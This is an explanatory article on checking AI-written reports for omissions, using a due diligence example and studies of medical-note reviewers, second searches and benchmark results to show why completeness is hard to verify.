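# Second searches, pooled findings and adversarial critics as checks for omissions in AI-written reports

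## What it would take to know that nothing important is missing

AI systems now write literature reviews, market studies, due diligence reports and other documents that draw many sources together to inform a decision. These documents can contain false statements or leave out something the reader needed. Checking for false statements is laborious but simple in principle, since the reader can compare each statement with its source. Checking for omissions is harder because the reader does not know what to look for. Three checks are meant to help: a separate search by a second model, the pooled findings of many searches, and a critic rewarded for naming what is missing. How well they can work depends partly on a point of logic, which is easiest to see in an invented example.

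A buyer is thinking of acquiring a mid-sized manufacturing company. The seller opens a data room, an online folder with a few thousand contracts, court filings, loan agreements and permits. An AI system reads them and writes a due diligence report that lists 40 material liabilities, including a pending lawsuit, a pension fund shortfall and the cost of cleaning up an old paint shop. Every entry has a page reference, and the buyer's lawyers check all 40 and find them accurate. The buyer must still decide whether the list is complete, because one missed guarantee in the annex to an old loan agreement could cost more than all 40 listed liabilities combined.

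In *From Data Room to Report*, Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system that they are developing with a German law firm. A language model sorts each document into one or more of 72 types, then uses the document to answer questions prepared for those types. It returns each answer with a supporting passage, or "not found". Lawyers correct the results, and the software drafts the report from the reviewed findings. Omissions could enter at several points. If the model mislabels a document, it will answer the wrong questions about it unless a lawyer notices. A liability may be missed if nobody prepared a question about it. The software also leaves a topic empty when the reviewed findings contain nothing on it, so the report looks the same whether there was nothing to find or the model missed something. Hübers and colleagues have not yet measured how complete the resulting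 reports are.

Other legal work gives a rough idea of how far AI systems still are from finishing a job in full. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) cites published scores on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. The leading system met every required criterion on about 7% of matters in May 2026 and on 25% in October. A matter can fail for reasons other than an omission, so these figures are not omission rates.

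### The terms

A *material item* is a fact, source, risk or argument whose absence could change what a reader concludes or does. Similarly, the IFRS Foundation, which publishes international accounting standards, calls information material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

The *target set* consists of all the material items that a complete report would contain. An *omission* is an item in the target set that is not in the report. Two ratios describe how well a report matches its target set. If S is the set of items in the report and T the target set, then

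recall = |S ∩ T| / |T|

precision = |S ∩ T| / |S|

where the bars count the members of a set and S ∩ T is what the two sets share. Recall is the share of the target set that the report contains, and precision is the share of the report's items that belong there. Suppose the company really has 50 material liabilities and all 40 entries are genuine. Recall is then 40/50, or 80%, and precision is 100%. If two of the 40 turned out to be debts that the company had already paid, precision would fall to 38/40, or 95%, and recall to 38/50, or 76%. The buyer can work out precision by checking 40 entries. To work out recall the buyer would need the number 50, which nobody has.

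Neither ratio means much alone. In early experiments for *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents in companies, several agents reached nearly 100% recall by copying out entire documents. A due diligence report that reproduced the whole data room would also omit nothing in it, but it would be useless. *DRBench* therefore lets an agent submit at most five findings more than the reference answer contains. Its designers allowed the extra five because even they could not guarantee that the reference answer included every relevant finding.

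Sometimes a report can't be checked for completeness because nobody has defined exactly what it should include. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies. Playing the violin was one, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate counts. Until someone defines "hobby", no list of them can be complete or incomplete. "Material liability" has the same problem. Two lawyers could agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether the report omits anything, because one would ignore a risk of €50,000 and the other would not. The buyer can reduce this problem by setting a definition before the search begins, such as any obligation that could cost more than €250,000 within five years. Some judgement will remain, for instance about how likely the cost must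 be, but disagreements about completeness will then be mostly about facts.

### Why omissions are harder to test than false statements

If the report contains a lawsuit that does not exist, a reader can check the entry against court records. An omission leaves no text to point at, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put it in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, their work on AI-written medical notes. The lawyers carefully checked all 40 entries, but their work bears almost entirely on precision.

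Auditors test separately for false entries and missing ones. In the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, "existence" means that the liabilities in the accounts are real, and "completeness" means that the accounts include everything they should. The relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to detect overstatement or understatement. An auditor who traces each ledger entry back to an invoice will catch invented debts, but won't find debts the company left out of the ledger. To look for those, the auditor has to start elsewhere, for example with the suppliers.

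One missing item is enough to refute the claim that a list of material liabilities is complete, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the claim. If a lawyer produces the guarantee in the annex, the list was incomplete. If the lawyer looks for a week and finds nothing, the list may be complete or the lawyer may have looked in the wrong places. AI search agents face the same difficulty when deciding when to stop. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 900 search tasks, describes it as telling "I have not found it yet" apart from "It does not exist". The agents tested sometimes stopped too early and sometimes padded their lists with doubtful answers.

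Database researchers call it the closed-world assumption to treat whatever is missing from a database as false, and the open-world assumption to treat it as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues note that the closed-world assumption is reasonable for something like a company's own register of employees, where a person cannot join without an entry. A buyer who concludes that there are no environmental claims because the report mentions none is making the closed-world assumption about a document that does not support it.

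### The indistinguishability argument

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reviewer's skill at judging items is not enough to establish that a list is complete. The proof assumes a reviewer who can tell at once whether any named item belongs in the target set. It also assumes that the reviewer can ask about fewer items than there are candidates missing from the list, and has no outside information about how large the target set is or what it covers.

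A case with five items shows how the proof works. The only possible liabilities are A, B, C, D and E, and the report lists A and B. The reviewer confirms both, then has time to ask about only two of the other three. The reviewer asks about C and D and learns that neither belongs. The company's target set could still be either {A, B} or {A, B, E}.

| Item | Answer if the target set is {A, B} | Answer if the target set is {A, B, E} |
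|---|---|---|
| A | belongs | belongs |
| B | belongs | belongs |
| C | does not belong | does not belong |
| D | does not belong | does not belong |
| E | reviewer never asks | reviewer never asks |

The two columns are identical, so the reviewer has the same evidence for both companies, although the report's recall is 100% for the first and 67% for the second. The reviewer will therefore reach the same verdict for both, and it will be wrong for one of them. Choosing other questions does not help. A reviewer who asks about D and E does not learn whether C belongs, and the same argument applies with C in place of E. If the answer to either question is "belongs", the reviewer has found an omission but still does not know about the third candidate.

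The same limit applies to a human reviewer, such as a partner at a law firm. The reviewer's judgement was already perfect, but the reviewer lacks candidates to judge. To tell the two companies apart, someone has to think of E, which the report's writer may have failed to do. Chen and colleagues conclude that a review that only removes wrong entries raises precision but doesn't change recall.

Failed searches still provide some evidence that the list is complete. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 50% probability that nothing is missing and a 50% probability that exactly one of C, D and E is missing, each equally likely. Negative answers about C and D raise the probability that the list is complete to 75%, and only a third negative answer, about E, would make it certain. The rise to 75% assumes that the missing item could as easily have been C or D as E. If E is the only kind of liability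 that the report's writer tends to miss, and the reviewer never thinks of E either, the two negative answers leave the probability at 50%. Much of the practical difficulty with AI reviewers comes from this second situation.

### Two ways out

Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't apply if the reviewer can name every candidate. With a third question in the toy case, the reviewer can ask about E and find out. Auditors sometimes work this way. The PCAOB calls testing every item in a population "100 percent examination", and gives as examples a population of a few large items and a test that the auditor can automate. An AI system that reads every document in the data room comes close to this, which is perhaps the best reason to have one. But the buyer cares about liabilities, and the data room may not show them all, since the seller may have left out a side agreement. The model can also read the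 right page and fail to see that a clause creates a liability.

A mechanical rule for deciding which items belong helps a great deal, but no simple rule of that kind identifies a material liability. Chen and colleagues showed models lists of 15 words and asked for every word that met a simple condition, such as containing a double letter. In tests from July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 with reasoning switched off, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines recall and precision. It scored 0.98 with reasoning switched on, which let it work through the words before answering.

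The other solution is to learn from another source how many items there should be. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a text that says 218 people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics; a database's count can then be checked against that number. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) uses the fourteen mountains higher than 8,000 metres. A list of thirteen is missing one, while a list of fifteen means that either an entry or the expected count is wrong. In the toy case, a reviewer who learns that the target set has exactly two members can stop after confirming A and B.

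Parts of a due diligence report can be checked against an outside count. If the land registry shows twelve mortgages on the company's property and the report lists eleven, the buyer knows that at least one is missing, though someone still has to find it. Even if the counts match, one false mortgage on the list could hide an omission. No registry covers all of the company's liabilities, and there is usually no outside count when the purpose of the work is to find out what the set contains.

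### Noticing, estimating and certifying

Chen and colleagues conclude from their proof that nobody can certify the absence of omissions under those limits, but that people can still notice omissions. A third aim, between certifying and noticing, is to estimate how many omissions are left. These aims require different evidence and are easy to confuse.

Noticing an omission means producing a *witness*, a specific missing item named so that someone can check it. When a reviewer names the guarantee in the annex, the buyer has 41 liabilities and knows that the first list was incomplete, but still doesn't know whether there is a 42nd.

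An estimate might put the number of material liabilities still missing at three to ten. It does not identify any of them, and it depends on assumptions about why the searches missed what they did. It can still be useful, because a buyer who trusts the estimate could offer a lower price, ask the seller to cover liabilities that surface later, or pay for another search.

Outside the two exceptions, no amount of reviewing is enough to certify that a report omits nothing material. "Three reviewers found nothing further" only describes three attempts to find omissions, but a buyer in a hurry may well read it as a certificate that none remain.

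### The three checks

In a *second search*, a model or person who has not seen the report searches the data room with the same question, and someone then compares the two lists of findings. The searcher isn't shown the report because seeing its 40 entries would influence where they look and what they skip. Anything that appears only on the second list is a possible omission, and a *judge* (a person or a model) decides whether it is real and material. The overlap between the lists can help estimate what both searches missed.

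To produce *pooled findings*, the buyer runs the same model many times, or runs several different models, and lists everything that at least one run found. An item is then left out only if every run misses it. The list also includes every run's mistakes, so the judge has more to sort. A tenth run adds little if it misses the same things as the first nine. If all ten skip the annexes to loan agreements, for example, the guarantee will still be missing from the list.

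A *critic* starts from the report and names what it lacks. The person running the check can reward the critic for each genuine omission, or set up a *debate*, in which two models argue before a judge and each gains when the other loses. This helps the judge, who no longer has to think of the guarantee and only has to look at the annex once the critic has pointed to it. But rewarding the critic for naming omissions can also encourage *false alarms*, which take up the judge's time with claimed omissions that are already in the report, untrue or immaterial.

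## Asking a reviewer what the report left out

The cheapest way to look for omissions is to give a second model the finished report, along with any sources it was based on, and ask what is missing. This can cost less than a US cent for a short document. Such a reviewer usually can't certify that a report is complete, by the indistinguishability argument, but it may still notice omissions. Researchers have tested this by deliberately removing things from documents and counting how often a model named them.

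### Spotting deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested about the easiest possible version of the task. It gave a model a complete document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked the model to list the deleted lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The model didn't have to decide which lines mattered, and an ordinary file-comparison program could have found the missing ones.

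They scored the answers from 0 to 100 with a measure that combines recall and precision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 71.2, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 69.6, both with reasoning switched on. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 49.3. No model scored above 40 on the code changes.

The same models were much better at noticing additions. When Fu and colleagues inserted stray lines instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code. Their scores for deleted lines were about 57 points lower on average. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single missing liability may be especially hard to find.

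Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text as it writes, because a deleted line leaves nothing to draw on. When they put a marker at each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the marker also showed the model where to look.

These models were from early 2025, and later ones may well be better at comparing two texts. But someone reviewing a real report has no complete version to compare it with, and the missing item is a fact that the report could have expressed in many ways.

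### The open question

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested this harder task on medical notes. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, and a second model reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems. They cite three published audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

They first needed notes with known omissions. Notes written by clinicians could not serve as complete examples, because models that audited 98 of them found material discrepancies with the transcript in every one. So the researchers had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other models check the list, and repaired each note until it matched the list. They then made a flawed copy of each note with exactly one change. The resulting benchmark has 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs the flawed copy lacks a fact, and in 202 it contains an added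 or altered one. The main results use 495 pairs, including 293 with a missing fact.

Fox and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, as the reviewer. They tested eight designs, covering every combination of three choices. They told the reviewer to check either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. They asked for either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10. They either asked once, or asked eight times and combined the answers.

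Their first measure, *paired discrimination*, is how often the reviewer rates the flawed note below its complete version, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, although the best of them had explicit instructions to look for missing information.

Even these figures overstate the reviewer's usefulness, because in practice there is no complete version of the note to compare against. A flag is useful only if the reviewer flags notes with omissions much more often than complete ones, and a doctor would learn almost nothing from the flags of either kind of design. The two yes-or-no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of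 the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a different model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did somewhat better. Paired discrimination for the two designs was 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content, and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One design flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete ones. Some of the improvement may have come from Gemini's reasoning, which could not be switched off completely.

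### Remedies that did not help much

An obvious response is to ask the reviewer for omissions more clearly. Fox and colleagues tested a reviewer prompt, already in commercial use, that included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line did not help. When they replaced it with an instruction to report omissions, the reviewer flagged 26% of flawed notes, up from 13% with deletion alone, and false alarms stayed at 12%. This was the most successful change of wording, but paired discrimination reached only 0.56.

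Asking the reviewer eight times instead of once added about 0.04 to paired discrimination on omissions. Adding completeness to the instructions and asking for a score instead of a verdict each added about 0.05. None of these changes let the reviewer separate flawed notes from complete ones without too many false alarms.

They also tried an automatic prompt optimiser called GEPA, which runs a prompt on examples, uses an account of the mistakes to rewrite it, and keeps the rewrites that score better. In the main experiment, the selected rewrite for the ordinary reviewer improved paired discrimination by 0.004 on consultations not used in the optimisation, much less than the variation between repeated runs.

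Giving the reviewer time to reason helped more. On a subset of the notes, reasoning raised paired discrimination for one plain prompt from 0.57 to 0.67. But it raised the score only from 0.64 to 0.65 for a prompt written by hand to catch omissions, with eight worked examples. Reasoning also made the reviewers better at catching added and altered content, so the gap between catching those errors and catching omissions did not close.

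### List the facts, then check each one

Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking what was missing. The model then has something specific to look for at each step, such as whether the note records the allergy to clindamycin.

They built one version as a series of separate steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
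2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by how much their absence would matter.
3. A third model reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. A further check looks again for any fact marked absent.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is still absent.

The last step matters because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average score. By the system's scoring, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. In a test on part of the benchmark, flagging a note when any critical fact was absent caught 20.6% of flawed notes, while a cut-off on the average score caught 7.6% with the same false alarm rate.

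The prompt optimiser wrote the other version in an early experiment. This prompt told the reviewer to list the important facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. It performed poorly at first because reasoning was switched off, which left the model little room to follow the instruction. With reasoning switched on, it worked better than any other single prompt in the study. Fox and colleagues ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if it scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two runs.

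| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| What the user receives | the missing fact and its severity | a score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | about $0.05 per run |

The single prompt catches more omissions and costs less, even when it is run three times. The separate steps raise fewer false alarms and identify the specific omission, so a doctor can check a missing allergy, for example, without rereading the whole transcript.

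Both versions still miss most omissions. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact, roughly the share in an audit of commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues ran alongside this study. At the rates in the table, the separate steps would flag 37 of those 150 notes and 23 complete ones. The single prompt would flag 55 of the 150 and 53 complete ones. These flags are worth following up, but a pass should reassure the doctor very little, because it lowers the chance that a note lacks an important fact only from 15% to about 12% with the separate steps and 11% with the single prompt.

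Most of the improvement seems to come from having the reviewer answer separately for each fact. When Fox and colleagues gave the ordinary reviewer a ready-made list of facts but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It reached 0.79 when a reviewer gave a separate answer for each fact on a similar list. A reviewer with both the list and time to reason reached only 0.70.

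The test may favour the method, because Fox and colleagues built the benchmark from lists of facts, and the same model wrote those lists and the ones in the separate-steps version. Two results count against this. A cruder list-then-check system, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts, matched the separate-steps version's paired discrimination. A physician co-author also judged ten notes on which the separate-steps version and the best ordinary reviewer disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and sided with the separate-steps version every time. But ten notes is a small sample, and the study comes from a company that sells evaluation tools.

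The false alarm rates differed on notes from real commercial scribes. The separate steps flagged 52% of notes with a verified omission and 22% of notes that the audit had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed. After Fox and colleagues chose a stricter cut-off for the single prompt, it flagged 32% and 5%. Anyone using this method will need to choose a cut-off using their own documents that have already been checked for omissions.

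The separate-steps system is also poor at detecting false additions, because an invented fact does not remove any real fact. It needs a separate check for false statements.

### Facts that appear twice

Both versions failed almost completely when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, the examination section might no longer record a finding that the doctor's conclusions still mention. Of the benchmark's 57 such notes, the version with separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false alarm rate alone would produce.

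It is debatable whether this is a failure. Strictly speaking, these notes omit nothing, so a reviewer who finds the fact elsewhere in a note is right to pass it. Excluding these 57 notes raises the detection rates to about 31% for the separate steps and 44% for the single prompt. Fox and colleagues reply that the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, so a reader would have to read the whole note to find it.

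When a report leaves a fact out of one section but includes it in another, how much the omission matters depends on how people read the report. A due diligence report might mention a guarantee in its history of the company's bank loans but leave it out of the list of liabilities. A buyer who reads only the list will miss it. If the buyer will rely on the list, the reviewer should check the list on its own.

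### Planted errors and false alarms

The reviewers of the medical notes had a transcript containing every missing fact. Chen and colleagues, also in August 2026, tested reviewers who had to supply the missing items from their own knowledge. For each of 240 definitions, they took a list of words that fit it according to the dictionary database WordNet. The reviewer saw the complete list, the list with two wrong words added, or the list with two correct words removed, and had to name any words to remove or add.

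They first tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024:

| Reviewer | Wrong words it caught | Missing words it named | Words it added per complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model looks much better at finding missing words, but it also proposed more than five additions to lists that were already complete. Some of these may have been good synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the false alarm figures in the last column are probably too high. Even so, a reviewer that proposes many words will name some of the missing ones partly because it makes so many guesses.

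This problem can't arise in the same way when a fixed rule determines the answer. In a second test, Chen and colleagues returned to their 15-word lists and simple spelling rules, and gave GPT-5.1 a list, its rule and a proposed answer to review. GPT-5.1 could find every missing word by checking all 15. It named 64% of the missing words, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the complete answers.

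To correct for this, Chen and colleagues subtract one rate from the other:

adjusted detection = detection rate − false alarm rate on complete lists

In the 15-word test, the difference for missing words is about 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 20, so it could be zero. For wrong words, it is 30 points (94% minus 64%), clearly above zero. On the dictionary task, GPT-5.1 named 57% of missing words but proposed additions to 84% of complete lists, a difference of −27 points. From the raw rates, it had seemed only moderately worse at finding missing words than wrong ones.

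The subtraction is rather harsh on the reviewer, because the first rate counts only the words that Chen and colleagues had removed, while the second counts any addition at all. The adjusted figure is a good guide to how much one learns just from the reviewer proposing something, which in these tests was little. It is a worse guide to how useful the proposals are when someone will check each one. If a reviewer names ten possible missing liabilities, a buyer can have a lawyer look them up, and finding one that is genuine and large may justify the time spent on nine false alarms.

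Chen and colleagues tested only one kind of review. They did not tell reviewers how many words were missing, give them a checklist of categories, combine several reviewers, or use reviewers from different model families. Any of these changes might raise the detection rate.

### Reviews that only delete

Many reviews ask only whether the statements in a draft are correct. The reviewer strikes out whatever fails. If D is the set of items that the reviewer deletes, and S and T are the report and the target set as before, then after the review

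recall = |(S \ D) ∩ T| / |T|

where S \ D means the items in S that are not in D. If every deleted item was wrong, none of them belonged to T, so the top of the fraction stays the same and so does recall. Precision rises because the report now has fewer wrong items.

Two of the 40 entries in the due diligence report were debts already paid. Deleting them raises precision from 95% to 100%, but recall stays at 76%, and a second or third round of the same review can't raise it. If the reviewer also deletes a genuine liability by mistake, recall falls to 74%. In the 15-word test, GPT-5.1 proposed deletions from 64% of the lists that contained no wrong words, so such mistakes are likely.

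Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system they ran to write school test questions and answer keys. The faults in the keys included 316 missing answers and 33 wrong ones. Over successive rounds of AI review, wrong answers became less common and missing answers more common. The evidence is weak because the model that classified the faults was unreliable. When it rechecked answers it had failed, it failed them again only a quarter of the time. Still, a buyer who wants a more complete report should explicitly ask the reviewer for additions, and should not take several rounds of corrections as evidence that little is missing.

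### Human reviewers

Human reviewers, by contrast, may be no worse at catching omissions than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Joshua Biro and others in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted factual errors.

This comparison is rough because the physicians were reviewing short messages, not consultation notes, and had no source document to check against. Fox and colleagues did not test people on their own benchmark. In the other studies they collected, human detection rates ranged from about 25% to 92%, with higher rates on easier tasks. These results give little reason to assume that a quick human review would find most omissions.

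### When no source contains all the facts

Listing the facts in a transcript and checking for each one in the medical note works because the transcript contains everything the note is supposed to record. The data room allows a similar check, in which a model lists the obligations in each contract and then looks for each one in the due diligence report. This should catch some liabilities that the first model read about but left out of the report. It can't catch a side agreement that the seller never uploaded, or a clause that the model listing the obligations fails to recognise as a liability.

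An incomplete list can make a reviewer worse. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to review answers that cited outdated internet standards. Given only the titles, dates and summaries of the old standard and its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. They then added a line from a register that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force because the entry for its replacement was missing. Gemini caught only one, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine. A warning that the register was incomplete restored most of the catches for both models but also brought back false alarms.

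An outdated citation is a false statement, so this experiment does not measure omissions directly. But a reviewer with a list of 60 expected liabilities could make the same mistake and treat the list as complete. It is worth telling the reviewer that the list may have gaps and asking separately for anything not on it.

A literature review or market study has no transcript or data room to check it against. The papers the first model read are a poor substitute, because the most serious omission may be a paper it never found. A reviewer can suggest missing papers from memory, much as Chen and colleagues' reviewers suggested missing words, but someone has to search the literature again to get a better list of what the review should contain.

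## Running a second search and comparing the lists

Medical researchers have long had two people do the same work to avoid missing studies. For a systematic review, which tries to gather every study relevant to a question, they search databases and then screen the results, reading each title and abstract to decide whether to read the full paper. Most organisations that set standards for such reviews recommend that two people screen separately, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*.

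*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of how much a second screener helps. The trial gave 280 volunteers 100 abstracts each and compared their decisions with those of two published reviews. One screener missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, and two missed 3%. But adding the second screener also raised the share of irrelevant abstracts that got through from 21% to 31%.

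The missed studies do not always change a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites two earlier investigations of the effect of having only one person screen. One found no change in conclusions, and the other found substantial changes in three of six cases.

In dual screening, two people read the same records, so neither can find a paper that the database search missed. A second search repeats the whole process, starting from the question.

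### Write down the question and the test

Both searchers need the same question and the same written test of materiality, or their lists will differ for reasons other than omissions.

Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, studied why models and researchers disagreed in six software engineering reviews. One task was to pick out studies carried out in the software industry. A model rejected a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not count a truck maker as part of that industry, while the researcher counted any company that develops software. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash erred in the other direction and accepted almost any abstract with a claim of relevance to industry. Keeping every paper that either Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini accepted would have left 228 of the 445 papers, compared with the 33 that the human judge chose.

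Mäntylä and colleagues recommend checking that a model understands the key terms before relying on it. The buyer of the manufacturing company could show both searchers a few sample clauses and ask which ones create a material liability.

A searcher who sticks to a precise test will also ignore a risk that nobody thought to define. It helps to ask for a separate list of anything else that might change the buyer's mind, and to leave that list out when comparing the two searches.

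### Keep the first report out of sight

For *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Large screened the same records without access to each other's answers. This separation is simple to arrange for two models, but parts of the first report can still reach the second searcher.

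Suppose the buyer wants both reports in the same format and gives the second model the first report's headings: litigation, pensions, environment, tax and employment. The model searches under each heading and finds much the same liabilities. The guarantee in the loan annex doesn't fit under any of them, so the second model has no more reason than the first to open the annex. The lists agree closely, but only because both searches used the same headings. The buyer could have put both lists into a common format after the searches.

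Leaks can also come from the web. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI research agents the topics of 72 published surveys of language model research and counted how many of each survey's papers the agents found. In 119 cases, an agent retrieved the published survey itself and so could have copied its references. When the researchers later tested newer agents, they replaced the survey's title with a neutral description of the topic and told the agents not to copy existing surveys. Anyone checking a report that is already online needs similar precautions.

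Because the second searcher doesn't see the first list, it spends most of its effort finding things the buyer already knows about. Showing it the list and asking for additions would take less effort, but the searcher would then be acting as a critic, and the buyer could learn nothing from the overlap between the lists.

### Choose what else to change

Even if the buyer changes nothing, the second list will differ from the first. Romanov and Niederer (2025), in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, ran the Deep Research products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three times each with an identical prompt. It asked for research articles on decomposition, a way of getting a model to split a problem into parts. They compared the reference lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number of different items on both lists together:

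J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

On average, the papers that appeared on both of two runs' lists made up 31% of all the different papers on those lists for ChatGPT, 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini. The share of each list that also appears on the other is higher. If the lists are equally long and J is the first percentage, this share is 2J / (1 + J), or about 47% for ChatGPT, 37% for Claude and 17% for Gemini, so more than half of the references still changed from one run to the next. The nine runs produced 157 different papers. Only three appeared in every run, and 87% were listed by only one company's product.

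The user asked only for "a number of" articles, so an agent could leave out a relevant paper and still meet the request. Some of the variation may just come from agents selecting different papers from a large literature.

Rerunning a search is easy, but it leaves to chance whether the second run looks anywhere new. The buyer can also change something on purpose:

| Change | What it may add | What it costs |
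|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Liabilities that the first wording steered the model away from | The question may shift, so the lists become harder to compare |
| Search terms | Documents that say "surety" or "comfort letter" where the first search looked for "guarantee" | More irrelevant results |
| Databases or search engine | Documents that the first index lacks or ranks too low | Subscriptions and duplicate records |
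| Language | Foreign contracts, court records and studies | Translation errors, and a judge who can read the originals |
| Starting documents | Leads that the first searcher never reached, for example by starting from the lenders' letters | Time spent on starting points that lead nowhere |
| Model | Clauses that the first model read without recognising the liability | More false alarms if the new model is weaker |

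New search terms are probably worth the extra effort when relevant documents do not state their subject explicitly. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies*, a committee of the European Academy of Allergy and Clinical Immunology used AI platforms to search for studies included in published reviews. The platforms found every randomised trial in two reviews, but only 17 of 48 observational studies in a third, on diabetes and tuberculosis. The 17 tended to be older and to state the link between the two diseases more explicitly in the title or abstract. Repeating the same search would probably miss many of the other 31 again.

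Changing the model may help less than expected, even leaving aside blind spots that come from related training. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) tested eight newer models and found that they mostly made the same screening decisions. Average agreement was 0.83 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The more expensive models improved results very little.

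Two searches that use the same search engine can miss the same items, even if their models and prompts differ. Suppose the company has 50 material liabilities, 10 of which appear only on scanned pages that the data room's search tool cannot read. Two models from different developers, with different prompts, both rely on that tool. Each finds 38 of the 40 liabilities that the tool can read, and 36 are on both lists. The Jaccard index is 36/40, or 90%, but both models have missed all 10 liabilities on the scanned pages. Similarly, two web research agents that use the same search engine will both miss any page that the engine never returns.

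Each searcher should keep a coverage record, a log of what it searched, opened and read. The record takes little effort to produce, and without it the buyer can't tell whether the second search looked anywhere the first hadn't.

### Run the search

A second search by an AI agent takes little effort, but it may find only a small share of the relevant papers. In *TaxoBench*, the best of the original seven agents, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the papers the surveys cited. The other six found between 3% and 15%. In the retest, GPT-5.6-sol found 24%, Qwen3.8-Max 25% and Kimi K3 21%.

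The newer agents reached these figures mainly by listing more papers. On average, o3 had listed 35 papers per survey with 29% precision, while Qwen3.8-Max listed 171 with 8% precision. Even if those two had found entirely different papers, together they would have found only 46% of the cited ones.

These figures probably understate how well the agents did. A survey's authors choose which papers to cite, and an agent may have found others that were just as relevant. But agents also do poorly on narrower tasks. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* describes a 2025 test in which ChatGPT's Deep Research found 11 of the 23 relevant articles on dental implants and added two that did not exist. It took 19 minutes, while the two human reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

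The low recall matters most when the second search finds nothing new. If the second searcher has a 25% chance of finding any given liability, it will miss an omitted one three times out of four.

### Match the items

The two lists will rarely use the same words. One model may write "guarantee of a subsidiary's loan", and the other "contingent obligation under Schedule 4 of the 2019 facility agreement". Someone has to recognise that these are the same liability, and how strictly they match entries can change the apparent overlap a great deal. Suppose each list has 40 entries and the lists really share 28:

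| Matching rule | Matches | Entries on one list only | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: same clause and similar wording | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Correct | 28 | 24 | 54% |
| Loose: same counterparty | 32 | 16 | 67% |

Strict matching creates extra work because eight liabilities reach the judge twice under different names. Loose matching does more harm because it pairs four entries on the first list with four different liabilities on the second, such as two separate guarantees to the same bank. The four on the second list may be omissions from the first report, but nobody will look at them again. It is therefore safer to match strictly, keep the original wording of both entries, and let the judge decide about near matches.

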